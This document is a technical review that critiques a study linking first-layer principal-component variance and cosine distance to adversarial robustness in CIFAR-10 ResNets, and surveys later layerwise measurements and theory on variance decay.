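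The argument has a gap because the loss has no term that rewards a template for being probable or for suiting the image it multiplies. If the batches are shuffled, template 5 multiplies whichever image happens to be fifth, so the template carries no information about that image or its label. Then $p(N \mid X, Y)$ equals $p(N \mid X)$, the two cancel, and the formula reduces to the ordinary $p(Y \mid X)$. NoL may still make a network more robust, but that has to be tested by experiment.

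### The six networks

All six networks are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. Panda and Roy trained three without templates, using standard, ensemble adversarial and PGD training, and three with templates.

| Training | Training images | Epochs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 120 | 88.8% |
| NoL | clean, times templates | 120 | 87.1% |
| Ensemble | clean, and FGSM images made on another network | 80 | 86.3% |
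| NoL + ensemble | as for ensemble, times templates | 120 | 86.4% |
| PGD | clean, and PGD images made on the network itself | 122 | 83.2% |
| NoL + PGD | as for PGD, times templates | 122 | 83.0% |

The other network in ensemble training had trained for only 31 epochs and reached 81% clean accuracy. The two ensemble regimes updated the weights with half the learning rate for attacked images that they used for clean ones. Template updates also used half the usual rate for attacked images, in both ensemble and PGD training.

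### Variance and distance in Conv1

Roughly the first 100 components of Conv1 accounted for 76% of the variance in the standard network and 90% in the NoL network. Panda and Roy took this difference as a sign that the NoL network had learned more about the data manifold.

But a rise from 76% to 90% also means a lower effective dimension, and a first layer could show the same rise merely by blurring the image a little more. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so filters that average over them produce activations with most of their variance in a few components, while filters that respond to fine edges spread the variance over more.

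From most to least variance in the leading components, the order of the six networks was:

1. NoL + PGD
2. PGD
3. NoL + ensemble
4. NoL
5. Ensemble
6. Standard

In Conv1, the variance curves for clean and attacked images coincide under both standard training and NoL, as expected for such a small attack. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM changes each pixel value by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The attack's variance is therefore under 2% of the images' variance, which would hardly be visible in a plot.

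Panda and Roy added the cosine distance for this reason. It gave the same order of networks along the leading components, with the smallest distance for NoL + PGD and the largest for standard training.

The agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it may seem, because a higher share of variance in the leading components can itself lower the distance. Suppose that an image's clean activations have a squared length of 100 in two networks. In one network, 90 of it lies along the first 100 components, and in the other 76. In both, an attack adds a change of squared length 1 within these components, at right angles to the clean vector. The cosine distance is then

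$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/90}} = 0.0055 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/76}} = 0.0065$$

The attack is the same, yet the distance is 18% higher in the second network.

### Where the ranking agrees with accuracy and where it fails

Under white-box PGD with seven steps, the six networks rank in the same order by accuracy as by variance. This is the best evidence in the study for using the measures as indicators of robustness. Six networks can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match would be very unlikely if the measures were unrelated to accuracy.

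The networks are not six unrelated cases, however. They combine three ingredients, and a simple calculation shows how much of the order follows from that. Suppose that each ingredient adds a fixed positive amount to a network's score, $p$ for PGD training, $n$ for NoL and $e$ for ensemble training. The six scores are then $p+n$, $p$, $n+e$, $n$, $e$ and 0. They fall in exactly the observed order whenever

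$$p > n + e \qquad \text{and} \qquad n > e$$

If variance and accuracy both behave roughly like this, a match across all six networks only requires both to show that every ingredient helps, that PGD training helps more than the other two combined, and that NoL helps more than ensemble training.

Results from black-box attacks contradict the last of these. In Conv1, the NoL network had more variance in its leading components and a smaller distance than the ensemble-trained network, so by both measures it should be more robust. But under black-box PGD with 20 steps, the NoL network classified 37% of images correctly, compared with 80.2% for the ensemble-trained network.

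For NoL and ensemble training, the distance predicted accuracy under white-box attacks better than under black-box ones, even though Panda and Roy measured it with a black-box attack, using FGSM images made on another network. However, the attacks used to measure the distance at Conv1 took one step, while those that reduced NoL's accuracy to 37% took 20.

The other failure is that the size of the difference in variance doesn't reflect the size of the difference in robustness. The NoL + ensemble network had nearly as much variance in its leading components as the PGD-trained network. Variance ranks the two networks in the right order, but under white-box PGD with 20 steps, the PGD-trained network still classified 57.3% of images correctly and the NoL + ensemble network under 5%.

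Panda and Roy noticed that the two networks had similar variance but different accuracy, and attributed this to having analysed only Conv1. This is plausible, since an attack can do its damage in any later layer. But it also counts against their conclusion that such measures are a valid gauge of susceptibility, because if so, a measurement of Conv1 can miss whatever makes a network fail.

### The four networks of 2018

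The 2018 version has no PGD-trained network, but it reports several kinds of robustness for the same four regimes, so one can compare the variance ranking with each kind. Its white-box attacks used iterative FGSM, which takes several small FGSM steps. All figures are for a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Rank by Conv1 variance | Accuracy, black-box FGSM | Accuracy, white-box iterative FGSM | Adversarial directions (share of images) |
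|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoL | 1 | 80.0% | 56% | 64 (about 15%) |
| NoL + ensemble | 2 | 83.1% | 49% | 32 (about 15%) |
| Ensemble | 3 | 80.9% | 19% | 64 (about 14%) |
| Standard | 4 | 65.3% | 26% | 128 (about 20%) |

The four networks form six pairs. The variance ranking agrees with white-box accuracy on five of these pairs and with black-box accuracy on four. NoL had the most variance, but NoL + ensemble had the highest black-box accuracy, which Panda and Roy attributed to having analysed only Conv1. The 2019 version of the study ranked these two networks in the opposite order by variance, so variance is weak evidence of which one is more robust.

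Ensemble training also had lower white-box accuracy than standard training, although its variance was higher. The only adversarial images in its training data were FGSM images from another network. When Panda and Roy added white-box images to the training data, accuracy under the same white-box attack rose from 19% to 59% for ensemble training and from 49% to 63% for NoL + ensemble.

The results for NoL depend heavily on the attack. In the 2018 version, FGSM did more damage to the NoL network at this budget than any other black-box attack, including a seven-step variant of PGD, and still left it with 80% accuracy. In the 2019 version, accuracy under black-box PGD with 20 steps was 37%, though the network used to make the attacks may also have changed. The white-box accuracy of NoL + ensemble fell from 49% under iterative FGSM to less than 5% under 20-step PGD. Such large drops are a reason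 to ask how strong the study's other attacks were.

Among the other datasets, NoL helped more on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. For CIFAR-100, Panda and Roy used a different network, ResNeXt-29, and its lowest accuracy across the black-box attacks was 60.3% with NoL and 44.2% with standard training. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 79% and 75.1%.

### Counting adversarial directions

The last column of the table above comes from a method that Tramèr and colleagues developed to estimate how many directions lead from an image to a misclassification. FGSM perturbs the image in only one direction, and a network could be robust in that direction but vulnerable in many others.

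The method starts with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to each other. Panda and Roy used matrices with between 4 and 128 rows. They multiplied each row $r_i$, value by value, with the signs of the gradient, which gives the changes

$$\epsilon\, r_i \odot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Each of these changes uses the full budget at every pixel. The changes stay at right angles to each other because multiplying two rows by the same signs doesn't alter their dot product. One then counts how many of the $k$ changes cause a misclassification.

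In a regular Hadamard matrix, every row has the same sum, $\sqrt{k}$. Each change therefore follows the gradient equally well, but less well than FGSM does. If the gradient is about equally large at all pixels and the loss is locally linear, each change raises the loss by $1/\sqrt{k}$ of what FGSM achieves. With 64 directions that is one eighth. An image for which all 64 changes succeed must therefore be close to a class boundary on many sides. (Regular matrices exist only when $k$ is a perfect square, such as 4, 16 or 64, so the counts of 32 and 128 must involve another kind.)

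On 350 random test images, Panda and Roy found 128 adversarial directions for about 20% of the images in the standard network. The largest number was 64 for both NoL (about 15% of images) and ensemble training (about 14%). A difference of one percentage point is only three or four images, so NoL and ensemble training are about equal on this measure. They are also nearly equal in accuracy under black-box FGSM, although NoL ranked ahead on Conv1 variance.

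Panda and Roy also plotted how the loss changes as an image is perturbed along two directions. One was the sign of the gradient in another network, as in a black-box attack, and the other was the sign of the network's own gradient, as in a white-box attack. In the standard network, the loss rose steeply in both directions. Ensemble training made it much flatter in the black-box direction, which fits its accuracy of 80.9% against black-box attacks and 19% against white-box attacks. NoL gave a softer surface than standard training, but the loss still curved more sharply in the white-box direction than in the black-box direction.

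Attacks made on NoL-trained networks also transferred less well. On MNIST, a standard network's lowest accuracy was 75.1% when the attacks came from another standard network and 85% when they came from a NoL-trained one. Panda and Roy attribute this to the softer loss surface. The weaker transfer could also be a sign of gradient masking, which would make the NoL-trained network's white-box accuracy harder to interpret.

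### The template changes what Conv1 receives

A NoL network multiplies every test image by the average template before Conv1. The images in the principal component analysis most likely went through this step too. This is an inference, but Panda and Roy say that NoL has a smaller effect in deeper layers because the input noise contributes less to the activations there, which suggests that the noise was present when they recorded the activations.

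If so, some of the difference in variance between NoL and standard training could arise before the first filter. A template with the same value everywhere would not change either statistic before the ReLU, because it would only scale all the centred activations equally.

A template that varies across the image, unlike a uniform one, can change each component's share of the variance even when the filters of Conv1 stay the same. Suppose three components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, where the largest describes the centre of the image and the other two describe its edges. A template with a value of 1 in the centre and 0.8 at the edges multiplies the two smaller variances by $0.8^2 = 0.64$, giving 6, 1.92 and 0.64. The largest component's share rises from 60% to 70%.

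The average template starts out almost uniform. Each value is the mean of 64 random numbers between 0.8 and 1, so it is close to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Any larger variation must develop during training. Panda and Roy show such variation on CIFAR-10, where the templates of a small convolutional network came to emphasise the region of interest over the background, with visible blobs of colour.

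The template also rescales the attack. A change of $\epsilon$ to a pixel reaches Conv1 as $\epsilon$ times the template value at that pixel. If attacks tend to change the background in ways that clean images don't, a template with lower values there shrinks the attack relative to the image and reduces the distance. This might be a real defence, since the later layers also receive the smaller change, but it wouldn't show that Conv1 had learned anything about the data manifold.

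One could separate the template's effect from that of the filters by multiplying the 700 images by NoL's average template, running them through the standard network, and computing the variance in its Conv1. If the first 100 components' share of the variance rose from 76% to nearly 90%, the template would account for most of the difference. Running unmultiplied images through the NoL network would test the filters without the template.

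The template can't explain the whole ranking, because PGD training without NoL came second. The comparison of standard, ensemble and PGD training is therefore cleaner evidence of how training affects Conv1, though it covers only three networks.

### Six networks and 700 images

Panda and Roy report one network per training regime. Networks trained the same way from different random starting weights also differ in variance and accuracy, so without repeated runs one can't tell how large a difference between regimes must be to reflect the training rather than chance. The 14-point difference between NoL and standard training may well be large enough, but the small difference between PGD training and NoL + ensemble is much less likely to be.

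The regimes differ in training length as well as training images. The ensemble-trained network had 80 epochs of training and the NoL + ensemble network had 120, so a difference between their results could come partly from the longer training.

The 700 test images also limit the analysis. They yield only 699 components, so the first 100 would carry at least 14% of the variance even if the layer spread it evenly over all its activations. The true shares of the leading components are probably somewhat lower than 76% and 90%. All the networks have this bias, but it is larger where the variance is more spread out, so the true difference between NoL and standard training may be larger than 14 points.

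The networks did not all face the same black-box attacks. For the four networks without PGD training, Panda and Roy made the attacked images on a standard network. For the two with PGD training, they used a PGD-trained network because it gave stronger attacks. This is a sensible way to test each defence, but it means that black-box accuracy doesn't rank all six networks on equal terms. The same is true of the distances if they came from the same two sources. The comparison between NoL and ensemble training isn't affected, since both faced attacks from a standard network.

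Even within the group of four, a standard source network resembles the standard target more than it resembles the others. Adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, so some of the large distance in the standard target may reflect this resemblance. A white-box attack on each network would avoid this problem and be a harder test.

The paper reports similar results for principal components, adversarial directions and loss surfaces on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and similar accuracies on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older architecture without shortcuts. The ResNet-18 results are therefore less likely to be a fluke of one dataset. Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the six-network comparison.

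The journal version adds Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and describes the learned noise as implicit adversarial data augmentation. That description fits poorly with templates that lower the loss. In the 2019 abstract, Panda and Roy wrote that robustness "in general, manifests in models with higher variance along the high-ranked principal components". The journal abstract omits this claim but still presents principal component analysis as a simple tool for visualising adversarial data. The omission makes the most general form of the claim less prominent but does not retract it.

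### Beyond the first layer

The ranking uses only Conv1, which may be a weakness. In an appendix, Panda and Roy looked at more layers in two further ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and one with NoL, each trained for 60 epochs. They recorded Conv1 and the outputs of Block1 to Block4.

NoL had more variance in the leading components in Conv1 and the first three blocks, but the difference shrank with depth, and NoL had no advantage by Block4. Panda and Roy attribute this to the input noise mattering less as more layers transform it. They also repeat their general reason for preferring early layers, which is that later layers are more specific to the classes.

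Their preference for early layers is in tension with their explanation for the mismatch in accuracy. If Conv1 is misleading because it is only one layer, including later layers should help correct this, but they consider the measure less applicable there. They acknowledge that a linear analysis can't fully describe what a network has learned and that a full description would need to combine the behaviour of all layers.

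The appendix also compares clean and attacked images beyond Conv1, using FGSM images made on another standard network at 8/255. In Block1, one block after Conv1, the leading components had slightly less variance for attacked images than for clean ones in the standard network, which is the less robust of the two. This is the first layer where the attack changes the variance. In the NoL network, the two curves still coincided. The appendix doesn't cover attacked images after Block1, and it reports variance rather than distance, so it doesn't show how far the attack moves individual images in the later blocks.

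## Clean and attacked images followed through the layers

Panda and Roy's measurements on attacked images stop at Block1. Later studies passed clean images and their attacked versions through a whole network and measured the gap between their activations at many depths. In networks without a defence, the gap is small in the first layers and large near the output. How much we can learn about robustness from a measurement in Conv1 therefore depends on how the later layers change a small gap.

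### The gap in undefended networks

In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) measured the gap in a ResNet-18 with the same layer sizes as Panda and Roy's. The network had only standard training and labelled 9,267 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They attacked these images with FGSM, iterative FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

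| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on the 9,267 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3/255 | 16.80% |
| Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 3/255 | 0.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | no fixed limit | 0.00% |

They recorded activations at ten checkpoints, from the image itself to the predicted label. At each checkpoint they divided the distance between an image's clean and attacked activations by the average distance between two different clean images. Both the Euclidean and cosine versions of this ratio mostly grew with depth, but they fell at the step from the 512 averages to the ten class scores. Training pushes the scores of different classes far apart, which enlarges the denominator, and ten scores can't reflect every change in 512 averages.

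The cosine ratio was lower than the Euclidean one at every checkpoint before the last. Steinberg and Munro suggest that this is because cosine distance doesn't depend on vector length. A more important reason is probably that, for vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine ratio of about 0.01. Cosine distance therefore makes the early layers look less affected than Euclidean distance does.

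Some of the growth was unavoidable, because Steinberg and Munro kept only the successful attacks. Every attacked image ended with a different label from its clean version, so the gap had to be large at the last checkpoint. Where the gap grew is more informative. Under iterative FGSM it rose smoothly, while under FGSM it jumped just after the class scores. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it jumped only at the very end, where the network assigns a label. This attack also changed the intermediate layers least, although it succeeded on every image. A small internal gap can therefore result from an efficient attack rather than a robust network.

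Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) used an overlap score instead in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*. For each layer, they mapped clean and attacked images together using t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. They counted an attacked image and its clean version as overlapping if the attacked image was closer to the clean version than any clean image of another class was. The score is the share of pairs that overlap.

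They applied it to two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The first, a wide ResNet with 28 convolutional layers, had a clean accuracy of 94.8%. The second, DENSER, a network with ten convolutional layers designed by evolutionary search, had a clean accuracy of 93.7%. A 100-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero, whether they limited the change to 8/255 per pixel or to a Euclidean length of 0.5.

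In both networks the score was close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 in the last ones. In the wide ResNet it fell sharply in the last of the three groups of residual blocks. Under the Euclidean limit, the wide ResNet's score dropped below 0.4 and stayed there from the 23rd convolution, while DENSER's did so only at its last convolution. DENSER kept clean and attacked images together through more of its layers, but it was no more accurate under attack than the wide ResNet.

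DENSER's score also behaved oddly under the 8/255 limit. It dropped sharply at an early convolution, returned almost to 1 a few layers later, and then fell to 0. Later layers have no access to the clean image, so they can reduce the attack's effect only by responding weakly to the directions in which it moved the activations. If that happened here, the early drop was not evidence of a harmful change. The drop may also be an artefact of t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances faithfully.

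In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) made t-SNE maps of activations in an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Clean and attacked activations differed substantially after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. These results need not contradict the high early scores, because Siddiqui and Breuel compared whole distributions of activations at single positions in the image, while Valentim and colleagues tested whether each attacked image stayed near its own original. A small shift shared by many images can separate the two distributions and still leave every image close to its original, as in the FGSM-trained networks of Ismalej and colleagues.

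The outputs of linear probes for simple concepts also tend to change only in late layers. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether an image has some property. In an exploratory test on a classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, iterative FGSM caused an image of a lemon to be classified as a tomato. The output of the probe for "sphere" changed in layer 11 but not in layers 0 and 6. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the output of the probe for "yellow" didn't change in any of these three layers.

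This is weak evidence about where an attack begins. The encoder was a transformer, not a convolutional network, and the example involves a handful of images. The probe for "sphere" also worked better in later layers even on clean images, and an early layer may change under attack in ways that this probe can't detect.

### How later layers amplify a small gap

For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the change in the activations of layer $l$ is approximately

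$$\Delta_l \approx J_l\, J_{l-1} \cdots J_1\, \delta$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how layer $i$ responds to small changes in its input. Because the matrices multiply, a modest amplification in each layer adds up to a large one. Bakiskan (2022), in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tracked it with a perturbation-to-signal ratio, which divides the length of the change by the length of the clean activations:

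$$\text{PSR}_l = \frac{\|f_l(x) - f_l(x+e)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $e$ is the attack. Suppose three networks each have 17 layers after Conv1, and each of these layers raises the ratio by a fixed percentage.

| Network | Ratio in Conv1 | Growth per layer | Ratio at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 20% | 133% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 89% |
| C | 6% | 10% | 30% |

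Networks A and B differ by only 2 percentage points in Conv1 but by 44 at the output, so a small early difference can be decisive. Yet comparing B with C in Conv1 gives the wrong order. B has the smaller early gap and ends with three times the ratio of C. (In a real network the growth varies from layer to layer and levels off once an attacked image differs from its original as much as a different image would.)

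The direction of the change matters as well as its size. If the later layers multiply one Conv1 activation by 20 and another by 0.1, shifting the first by 0.1 moves the output by 2, while shifting the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.01. Both shifts have the same Euclidean distance in Conv1. An attacker who follows the gradient of the whole network looks for the first kind of shift, and random noise mostly doesn't produce it.

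In Bakiskan's CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio grew with depth after standard training but remained limited after adversarial training. The gap between the two widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. This supports examining several early layers rather than just one, because the networks differ in how fast the ratio grows.

Adding a constant to every activation in a map lengthens the vector of clean activations and so lowers the ratio, even though the batch normalisation that follows a convolution would remove the constant. Subtracting the average clean activation before computing the ratio would avoid this weakness.

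### CKA before and after adversarial training

Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks shows whether a defence changes the gap between clean and attacked activations. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) makes this comparison in ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare each layer's clean and attacked activations.

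They trained the networks with ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning and supervised contrastive learning. In contrastive learning, the network learns without labels to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image, and a linear classifier is then trained on top. Supervised contrastive learning also treats images with the same label as similar. After standard training, clean and attacked activations differed clearly under all three methods, especially towards the end of the network. After adversarial training with five-step PGD at 8/255, the two were much more alike.

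The contrastive network was a partial exception. When Ghofrani and colleagues trained only its encoder (everything below the linear classifier) on attacked images, similarity dropped in the intermediate layers. On CIFAR-10, this network classified 11.9% of images correctly under 40-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 32.5% for the adversarially trained supervised network. Training the encoder and classifier together on attacked images reduced the drop in similarity and made the network more robust. Larger attack budgets during training also raised similarity, mainly in the later layers.

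In Ghofrani and colleagues' experiments, similarity near the end of the network and robustness rise together. They conclude that increasing the similarity improves robustness, but the changes in training could have caused both. Adversarial contrastive training directly rewards similarity between clean and attacked activations. Just before the output, similarity is almost the same thing as robustness, because a network that gives an image and its attacked version nearly the same class scores will usually give them the same label.

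Other CKA results agree on undefended networks but less on defended ones, where adversarial training narrows the gap between clean and attacked activations in the late layers without always closing it. Valentim and colleagues summarise *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani and colleagues, 2022) as finding high similarity in early layers and, without a defence, similarity near zero in the final layer. Ghofrani and colleagues add that the same study found less specialisation between the layers of robust networks, and a strong effect of overfitting on the deeper layers. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on attacked images, clean and attacked activations were similar in early layers but still diverged in the last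 one.

CKA may not measure this gap reliably. Murphy and colleagues found that it is biased upward in small samples, and this bias grows with the number of dimensions. Early layers usually have more activations than late ones, so the bias could exaggerate how much similarity falls with depth.

A few extreme images can also dominate the score. In a layer with a single activation, linear CKA equals the squared correlation. Suppose the activations of 100 clean images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack moves one image's activation from 0 to 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. CKA falls from 1 to 0.50. Conversely, if one image's activation lies 30 standard deviations away from the rest and doesn't move, CKA stays at about 0.81 even when the attack replaces the other 99 values with unrelated ones. A low or high CKA should therefore be reported with a second measure,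 such as the share of images whose activations moved by more than a fixed distance.

### Retraining some of the layers

Measuring a gap doesn't show which layers cause the wrong label. Training some layers on attacked images and the others on clean ones is a more direct test. Siddiqui and Breuel started with a fully trained network, reset some of its layers to random weights, and retrained only those layers. They used two VGG networks and two ResNets, and tested them with 200-step PGD.

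On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers of a standard network on attacked images made it robust, but retraining only the late layers didn't. Conversely, retraining the first two of six modules in an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18, the largest gain came from the first layer, and the gains levelled off after seven layers.

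Siddiqui and Breuel call retraining the early layers "both necessary and sufficient", which is a stronger claim than their ImageNet results support, because modules in the middle of a ResNet-50 also played a dominant role there. They attribute this shift partly to the larger dataset and to most of the weights being in the later modules. The higher modules also mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with large images, than on CIFAR-10. Conv1 may therefore be a better place to measure robustness in a small CIFAR-10 network than in networks for large photographs.

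They also found that resetting early layers of a standard ResNet-50, without retraining, tended to raise its accuracy under attack. This result needs caution because the random weights were not trained to resist attacks, and resetting layers usually harmed clean accuracy severely. The reset may have disrupted the gradients that PGD follows, or removed the fine detail that attacks use.

Bakiskan moved the boundary one layer at a time in a ResNet and a VGG network for CIFAR-10. Training used ten-step PGD and testing used 100-step PGD, both at 8/255.

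| Trained first, then frozen | Retrained from random weights | Result as the boundary moved |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, on attacked images | Later layers, on clean images | Loss under attack fell steeply with the first few adversarially trained layers; ResNet accuracy stayed near zero for about the first quarter |
| Later layers, on clean images | Early layers, on attacked images | Loss reached the fully adversarially trained network's level with as few as four retrained layers |
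| Early layers, on clean images | Later layers, on attacked images | Training collapsed to guessing once the frozen part of the ResNet reached into Block3 |
| Later layers, on attacked images | Early layers, on clean images | ResNet loss rose along a smooth curve as more layers had clean training; VGG loss moved up and down |

Bakiskan prefers loss to accuracy when accuracy is near zero, because loss still depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers. With two classes, a network misclassifies an image whether it gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 or 0.01, but the loss is 0.71 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

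However, loss can fall a long way without the network becoming useful. Assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 and an accuracy of 10%, while the standard networks had losses in the tens under attack. A network may therefore reach the loss of a fully adversarially trained four-layer network without reaching its accuracy.

The collapse in the third row fits the idea of amplification. Bakiskan attributes it to the attack growing so much in the frozen layers that the remaining layers can't learn from their output. A shortage of weights is an unlikely cause, since Block4 alone holds about 8.4 million of the ResNet's 11.2 million. But the collapse may also occur because too few layers are still being trained, or because the frozen layers have discarded features that would have survived the attack.

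Bakiskan also retrained single layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Retraining an early layer generally reduced accuracy under attack much more than retraining a late one. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers are unreliable, but the overall trend appears in both architectures.

Gowda and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024, suggesting that fixed early features help the later layers adapt. They started from a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reset one or more of its four blocks, and trained only these on attacked images. Updating the first block alone lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while updating later blocks lowered it less. These drops are presumably relative to full adversarial training, since a standard network has almost no accuracy to lose under a strong attack.

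The results may conflict partly because the two studies divided their networks differently. It isn't clear that Gowda and colleagues' four blocks include Conv1, the layer that gave Siddiqui and Breuel the largest gain. Siddiqui and Breuel's gains also continued into Block2, beyond the single block that did badly for Gowda and colleagues. However, Gowda and colleagues still got low accuracy when they updated Block1 and Block2 together, so the different divisions can't fully explain the conflict. Siddiqui and Breuel trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images for 300 epochs, and differences in training may account for the rest.

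Even if retraining early layers always worked, it wouldn't prove that the vulnerability lies there, because most of the damage could still happen in later layers. The retrained layers learn from gradients that pass through the fixed later ones, so they can learn to suppress the changes that the later layers would amplify.

### Where to measure

There is a good case for including the early layers, because training them on attacked images often has a large effect and the ratio Bakiskan tracked separates standard from robust networks fastest there. The case for using Conv1 alone is much weaker, because Panda and Roy's PGD-trained and NoL + ensemble networks had similar variance in Conv1 but very different accuracy under white-box PGD. Differences in amplification after Conv1 could explain this, though nobody has measured them in those two networks.

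Near the output, the gap between clean and attacked activations usually follows accuracy, but computing it requires running the attacked images through nearly the whole network, and getting the predicted labels would then take little more computation. Measuring the gap at every layer is more useful than measuring it only near the input or output, because it shows where the gap grows.

Such a profile may predict accuracy in some architectures but not in others. In *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos tracked a signal-to-noise ratio through the layers of nine networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. The signal came from activations in the tumour region and the noise from the surrounding tissue. Fiorentinos also trained a linear probe at each convolutional layer to predict the image's class, in order to compare the probe's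 accuracy with the ratio.

In VGG16 and VGG19, the signal-to-noise ratio and the probe's accuracy largely rose together through the early and middle layers. In ResNet50, the ratio peaked early and then declined, while accuracy kept rising. The two had no consistent relation in DenseNet121, in which every layer within a block receives the outputs of all the layers before it. When Fiorentinos added strong random noise to the scans, the ratio tracked accuracy less closely even in the VGG networks, where it fell markedly while the probes in the final layers remained almost perfect.

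None of this involved adversarial attacks, and random noise rarely points in the directions that the later layers amplify most. The contrast between architectures is still relevant because a shortcut changes how a gap passes through the network. In a VGG network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so weakening a disturbance in one layer weakens it for all later layers. In a residual block, the shortcut adds the incoming change to the output, where it survives unless the convolutions cancel it. The gap can therefore be small in the block's convolutions while the shortcut carries a large one past them. In a ResNet, the gap should be measured after the addition, and the resulting profile isn't directly comparable with one from a VGG network.

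## What theory says variance and distance can and cannot show

Later layers can turn a small gap in Conv1 into a large one, so variance and distance might be reliable with a better choice of layer or attack. Two mathematical results help answer whether they would be. One is a theorem from neuroscience about how fast variance must fall in a smooth code, which several researchers have used to explain robustness. The other is a lower bound on the smallest change that can alter a network's label. This bound depends on quantities that neither variance nor distance captures.

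### How fast variance must fall

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice looking at photographs. The variance along the $n$th principal component of the responses fell roughly as $1/n$. This held even after the researchers removed the correlations between pixels in the photographs, so the pattern was not simply a result of those correlations.

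Stringer and colleagues then proved that a smooth code could not have a much slower decline. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, restate the theorem in terms that also fit artificial networks. Suppose that the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface within the space of all images, where $d$ is the number of independent ways in which an input can vary. A function $f$ turns each input into $N$ activations, and $N$ goes to infinity. If $f$ is continuous and differentiable, the variances $\lambda_n$ must fall faster than

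$$n^{-(1 + 2/d)}$$

For the orientation of a line, $d$ is 1 and the critical exponent is 3. For photographs, $d$ is unknown but presumably large, which puts the critical exponent close to 1. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimates the dimension of the mouse responses at about 150 for the full set of 2,800 images and about 15 for a random subset of 32. The critical exponent would be 1.013 for $d = 150$ and 1.13 for $d = 15$, so even a tenfold error in $d$ changes it only slightly.

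A code that Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, use for a related purpose shows where the exponent comes from. Its input is an angle $\theta$, and it has two activations for every frequency $n$:

$$n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$$

The variance of each activation is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. A wave with $n$ cycles also changes $n$ times as fast as a wave with one, so a small change in the angle moves this pair of activations by a squared amount proportional to $n^2 \cdot n^{-\alpha}$. The squared sensitivity of the whole code is therefore

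$$\sum_n n^{2-\alpha}$$

With infinitely many frequencies, this sum is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3. The fine waves carry little variance, but they react so strongly to small changes that they can dominate the sensitivity.

More input dimensions allow more waves of similar frequency. For $d$ input dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency $f$ grows as $f^d$, so the $n$th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. Its contribution to the squared sensitivity is $n^{2/d} \cdot n^{-\alpha}$, and the sum is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than $1 + 2/d$. This sketch assumes a code built from waves, but the theorem covers smooth codes in general.

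### Finite networks and the missing converse

The following table gives the squared sensitivity of the angle code when it contains a limited number of frequencies.

| Exponent | 100 frequencies | 10,000 frequencies | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 9.79 | infinite |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | infinite |

Slow decay makes the code more sensitive at any width, but the sensitivity becomes infinite only in the last column, which doesn't describe any real network. Kong and colleagues took the theorem to mean that with an exponent below 1, small changes to an image could cause unbounded changes in the activations, and they linked this to adversarial examples. But *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary convolutional networks are Lipschitz continuous, which means that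 each network has a constant $K$ such that the output never moves more than $K$ times as far as the input. This is also true of the robust networks in which Kong and colleagues measured exponents well below 1.

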